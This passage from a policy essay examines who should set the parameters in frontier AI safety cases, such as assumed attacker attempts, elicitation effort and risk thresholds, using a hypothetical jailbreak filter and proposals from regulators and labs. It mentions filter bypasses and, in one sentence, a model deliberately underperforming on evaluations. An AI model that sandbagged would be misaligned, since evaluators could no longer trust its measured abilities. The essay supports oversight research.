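This rule is stricter than it sounds. Tests of an existing model rest on three assumptions: that the testers considered every route to harm, that a model that fails the practice tasks would also fail the real ones, and that the testers drew out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify all three for human misuse, but they see no clear way to justify the last two for a model acting on its own. Forecasts about future models need seven more assumptions, including that warning signs will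 appear early enough to act on. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can robustly justify this assumption about warning signs today.

A reviewer who applied the rule literally might therefore have to halt most frontier training now. Barnett and Thiergart would probably accept that. A government that didn't accept it would have to tell reviewers how good a justification needs to be, and would then be setting a parameter itself.

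Martino Lena makes a more modest proposal for a public list of judgment calls, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Each developer would record what it decided at every point and on what principle. The EU's AI Office could draft the list from documents that companies have already published and add it to the next revision of the Code of Practice. The main benefit is that developers' choices would be easier to compare. If four companies count refusals as correct answers and a fifth counts them as wrong, the Office can ask the fifth to explain.

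Comparing developers' choices only reveals outliers, though, and there won't be any if every developer assumes 100 attempts. A company can also record a lenient choice honestly and keep it. The list still seems worth having. It takes little work, and every stricter arrangement needs something like it, because a regulator can't overrule a parameter it doesn't know about.

### Having a public authority set the number

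ARI, the campaign group behind the September letter to the Senate, would no longer let developers set the standard. In July it said that those who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". Under its detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), developers could advise on federal safety standards but not write them.

Under the plan, licensed private examiners could eventually help the government check whether a developer follows its own framework, which is a technical matter. The government alone would always decide whether the framework is strict enough, which is a policy matter. In the filter example, a private examiner could confirm that the developer had assumed 100 attempts and tested accordingly, but only the government could rule that 100 was too few.

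*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a 2026 forum post, combines this with the safety case. A regulator would set the tolerable level of risk, and each of the ten to twelve largest developers would have to argue that its systems stay within that level. A developer could then win approval by producing better evidence, but not by "negotiating the standard down".

A government that wanted to define attackers would need a scale, and the industry doesn't have a common one. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' frameworks. Four frameworks didn't describe attackers for either weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Others used phrases such as "well-resourced" without explaining them. Magic, a small developer, gave the most exact description, of a talented computer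 science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing.

Zhang's alternative describes an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, facilities, money and time. Each has four or five levels, and the levels for money are based largely on what real attackers have spent. The lowest level covers up to $1,000 and the next up to $50,000. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 had costs within those two levels. The two cyber "novices", one with up to $1,000 and the other with up to $30,000, would no longer share a label, because the second reaches a higher level.

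Developers would fill in this profile before seeing any test results, much as medical researchers register a trial in advance, and an outside body would check that the tests matched it. A developer could then no longer decide after a bad score that the attacker it chose had been too strong. Zhang leaves the choice of attacker to the developer, but a government could adopt the same scale and specify which levels a safety case must cover.

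### Who picks the reviewer?

All of these proposals need someone to examine what the developer did. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving private auditors more freedom than most reviewers have had so far. Auditors would define their own measures and criteria instead of validating those the company chose. They would state the assumptions their findings depend on, and the findings would lapse automatically if a key assumption stopped being true. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

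A company that can choose its auditor may look for a lenient one, as struggling insurers could. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on their rigour and assign the best ones to developers at random. The developer would still write its own threat models and risk reports, but the evaluator would see unredacted versions and publish its disagreements.

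Alternatively, the government could do the work. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for federal law, gives the leading role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, which would have to evaluate models before release. But *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, points out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A lenient assumption would therefore go unchallenged whenever CAISI had too few staff to finish on time. The commentary also notes that, with only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster than building a private auditing industry.

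Experts have no settled view on how to divide the work. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts about this in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, using a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds? | Average answer |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies together, for example with companies choosing within government limits | −0.03 |
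| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The third option is closest to a floor, and the experts were neutral about it. They preferred panels, but a panel is harder to use for deciding acceptable risk. Chile's panel forecasts a copper price, which can eventually be checked against the market price. A panel on acceptable risk would be combining its members' values, so the result would depend heavily on who its members were.

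### Parameter by parameter

A developer that wants to release a model gains from a lenient value of every parameter, so only the other considerations help to distinguish one parameter from another.

| Parameter | Value or fact? | Who knows most? | Would an error show in time? | Candidate chooser | Candidate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker strength | Fact, except for how unusual an attacker to plan for | Security agencies for skilled attackers, developers for their own users | Partly, in the logs of banned accounts | Government | Yearly comparison with logs and incidents |
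| Elicitation effort | Mostly fact | The developer | Often, when outsiders get more out of the released model | Developer, above a public floor | A reviewer repeats some tests with more effort |
| Threat scope | Value for which harms count, fact for how they could happen | Nobody has the full picture | Often only after something goes wrong | Legislature for the harms, developer for the routes | Outsiders search for missing routes |
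| Acceptability threshold | Value | Nobody has special authority | No | Legislature, or a body that answers to it | Published reasons and a regular vote |
| How long the case stays valid | Fact | Developers and public testing institutes | Usually within months | Regulator sets the maximum | New tests at expiry |

Governments have the better claim to define the attackers that safety cases assume, because they know about attacks that companies have never seen and because a shared definition makes safety cases comparable. The strongest objection is that every developer would share any mistake in the definition, as happened at American nuclear sites. Letting developers assume a stronger attacker would help only if some of them chose to. *After Mythos*, a set of recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls for US intelligence to send AI companies timely threat information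 at suitable levels of secrecy. This would improve the definition whether governments or developers wrote it.

The developer's knowledge matters most in elicitation, so a regulator should probably set only a minimum. But a minimum can become the norm, because a developer that has met it gains little by trying a better way to bring out a dangerous ability. If a reviewer repeated a few tests with ten times the token budget, the developer would have a reason to look for that ability first. Neither measure helps much against a model that deliberately underperforms, since using more tokens may reveal nothing.

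Legislatures already choose part of the threat scope. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, American bills define a catastrophe by deaths and financial damage, while the EU also counts disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. Testing can't show which list is right. The objection to a legal list is that it will always lag behind new threats, and a developer may stop looking once it has covered the list. The law would also have to require a single total for the risk from all routes to catastrophe, so that a developer couldn't pass by splitting the risk into separate cases.

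The question of who should choose the acceptability threshold has the clearest answer in principle, but that answer may be the least likely to work in practice. A politician who names a tolerable chance of a thousand deaths will have to defend it after the first accident, so legislatures may prefer words like "unreasonable". Euro-area governments with a deficit limit produced more optimistic forecasts, and a developer facing a firm limit on risk would also have a reason to understate its estimates. A public number would do little good unless someone other than the developer controlled some of the inputs to those estimates.

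A maximum period of validity is the easiest of the five to set and correct. Developers might treat renewal as paperwork, so the automatic lapse that Brundage and colleagues propose would be a useful addition. A case that depends on a filter should end on the day somebody publishes a way to bypass it, even if the period of validity has not expired.

### The filter example with a divided choice

The hypothetical filter from earlier lets through 0.1% of attempts in the developer's tests, and it passes because the developer assumes there will be only 100 attempts.

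Now suppose that a regulator defines three levels of attacker, who make 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, and requires this kind of model to withstand the middle one. It also requires testers to spend at least two weeks attacking the filter with the best published methods before they report a success rate. The developer's own testers had spent two days, and the longer test doubles the measured success rate to 0.2%. The developer is free to assume a stronger attacker, but it may assume a weaker one only if a reviewer assigned by the regulator accepts its reasons.

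The developer argues that nobody gets 1,000 attempts because it bans suspicious accounts. The reviewer finds in the logs that banned users typically return with two more accounts. At about 100 attempts per account, the reviewer accepts a figure of 300.

| Arrangement | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Result at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses everything | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | Pass |
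| Regulator sets the attacker only | 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% | Fail |
| Regulator also sets the testing floor | 0.2% | 1,000 | 86% | Fail |
| Reviewer accepts 300 attempts | 0.2% | 300 | 45% | Fail |
| Developer then improves the filter | 0.03% | 300 | 8.6% | Pass |

The developer has to make the filter roughly six times better. Without the reviewer's concession, the filter would have had to be about twenty times better, so the developer benefited a lot from honest evidence about the bans.

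The second row shows why fixing one parameter isn't enough. If the regulator set the number of attacker attempts at 1,000 but didn't set rules for testing, a developer whose testers gave up early enough to report 0.01% would pass with the same leaky filter. German banks did something similar when the regulator fixed the share of a loan lost in a default but let the banks estimate the chance of default.

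This division also shifts the burden of proof. Under the old arrangement, a developer could ignore a critic who said that real attackers make 1,000 attempts. Now the developer has to prove that they make fewer, using evidence from its own logs. People can still dispute whether the middle level is right, but that dispute covers every company and doesn't have to be settled before any one company's release date. The regulator should also record the 300 as an exception and keep the level at 1,000, much as one nuclear commissioner proposed for the vehicle bomb. If reviewers granted every applicant an exception, the level would no longer constrain anyone.

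However, this split doesn't stop the developer from raising its limit from 10% to 50%, which would let the fourth row pass. The remaining disagreement would then be about how much risk is tolerable.

### How far does the comparison with finance hold?

Much of the evidence for such a split comes from pensions, insurance and banking, which differ from AI in several ways that matter here.

The most serious problem is the lack of data. Petroni could compare insurers' reserves with later claims, and the German bank study covered more than 200,000 loans, but catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons. If nothing goes wrong in n years of use, we can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/n. Showing that a model's risk is under 0.1% a year would therefore take about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe, or 250 years with a dozen models in use. Back-testing can work only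 on the inputs, such as how many attempts attackers made, how long a filter lasted, or how much better a model performed once outsiders had built tools for it. The parties argue mostly about these inputs, but back-testing them can't reveal a route to harm that everybody missed.

Models also change within months, while a pension fund has decades to correct its errors. By the time evidence about a model's safety case arrives, the developer may have replaced the model. The evidence is still useful for judging the people who made the estimate. If a developer predicts three times in a row that its filters will last a month, and each time they fail within a week, there is reason to doubt its fourth prediction.

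There are too few AI developers to repeat the statistical studies of pension assumptions. If one of five companies chose optimistic parameters, that might reflect sincere optimism rather than self-interest. But a regulator can supervise five companies far more closely than thousands of pension plans. ARI imagines a standing team of 10 to 12 federal examiners inside each large developer, like the Federal Reserve's staff at the biggest banks. Even for twelve developers, that would take fewer than 150 people.

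Finding those 150 people could be difficult. Any competent actuary can recalculate a pension debt from the plan's records, but testing a frontier model properly takes access to the model, a lot of computing power and skills that the developers pay heavily for. The state does already have some experience. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), and every major American developer was taking part voluntarily. That is enough to set minimum testing requirements, though probably not to design each company's tests.

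Finance also has agreed formulas, so once a law fixes the discount rate, the size of a pension debt largely follows. Cars and aircraft software have engineering standards that match the amount of checking to the level of risk, but *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that frontier AI has no such standards, so developers decide how much checking is enough. Fixing a parameter therefore settles less in AI than in a pension valuation, because the developer still chooses the argument that uses it.

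Despite these differences, an AI developer with a release date has at least as much reason to prefer a convenient number as a company with a pension shortfall. Finance is a decent guide to the direction of the errors, but a poor guide to their size.

### Capture, secrecy, stale numbers and building to the test

An industry can capture the body that sets its parameters, as critics feared when the nuclear regulator removed weapons from those it assumed an attacker would have. Buhl and colleagues see this risk in both general rules and case-by-case review. Lobbyists may find one rulemaking easier to influence than many separate reviews, but case-by-case judgment leaves more room for favours, and a regulator that never writes standards may never develop its own expertise. ARI's plan would pass examiners' fees through a common fund, cap how much an examiner can earn from one developer, rotate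 the teams and restrict moves between examiners and developers. These measures protect the examiners from capture more than the standard itself. A more relevant remedy for the standard is the one GAO obtained for a time in nuclear security, where one group estimated the threat before another heard what it would cost to meet it.

Governments also have their own motives, and may want a national champion to win or a troublesome company to lose. One safeguard Anthropic suggests would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant danger, and not on its own assessment of risk. But an agency that thought 100 attempts was absurd would then have to wait for the evaluator to agree. ARI would instead allow emergency orders that lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. That seems the better protection, because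 it limits how long a mistaken order can last but still lets the government act when the evaluator is wrong.

Secrecy is already a problem in the United States. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* describes a June 2026 order that selects models by their cyber ability, measured on a classified benchmark. Developers give the government access to these models for up to thirty days before release. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* reports that the White House plans to keep the framework secret, and that the process ran for its first eight weeks without published criteria. During that time the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. A public authority had taken over part of the choice, and outsiders could see even less of the reasoning than they can in a system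 card.

Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a full account of the assumed attacker would help real ones. But a government can keep the secret part small by publishing how many attempts and how much money it assumes the attacker has, while withholding the intelligence behind those figures. It also needs an auditor with clearance to read the withheld material, a role GAO played in nuclear security.

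A published number can become outdated. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that clear cyber thresholds are hard to set because the security landscape keeps changing, and what counts as an advanced ability today may soon be routine. A rule can partly update itself if it fixes the attacker's budget and lets the token count vary. At AISI's prices, $1,000 paid for about 100 long test runs. If the price halves, the rule would require about 200 runs without being amended. ARI would also forbid any new standard from lowering the previous margin of safety. This would prevent a gradual retreat like the one Congress made on pension rates, but it would also lock in a margin that turned out to be wider than necessary.

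The last risk is that developers tailor their defences to the test, as the guards at one nuclear site did. A developer could tune its filter to stop exactly the attacks in the official exercise. The experts in the survey broadly agreed that a threshold can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The usual remedy is to publish the required level but keep the test attacks secret and draw new ones each time. Examiners could also test somewhat past the required level, without saying how far, and report how quickly the protection fails. If a filter passes by withstanding 1,000 attempts but collapses at 1,100, its developer and the regulator would both want to know.
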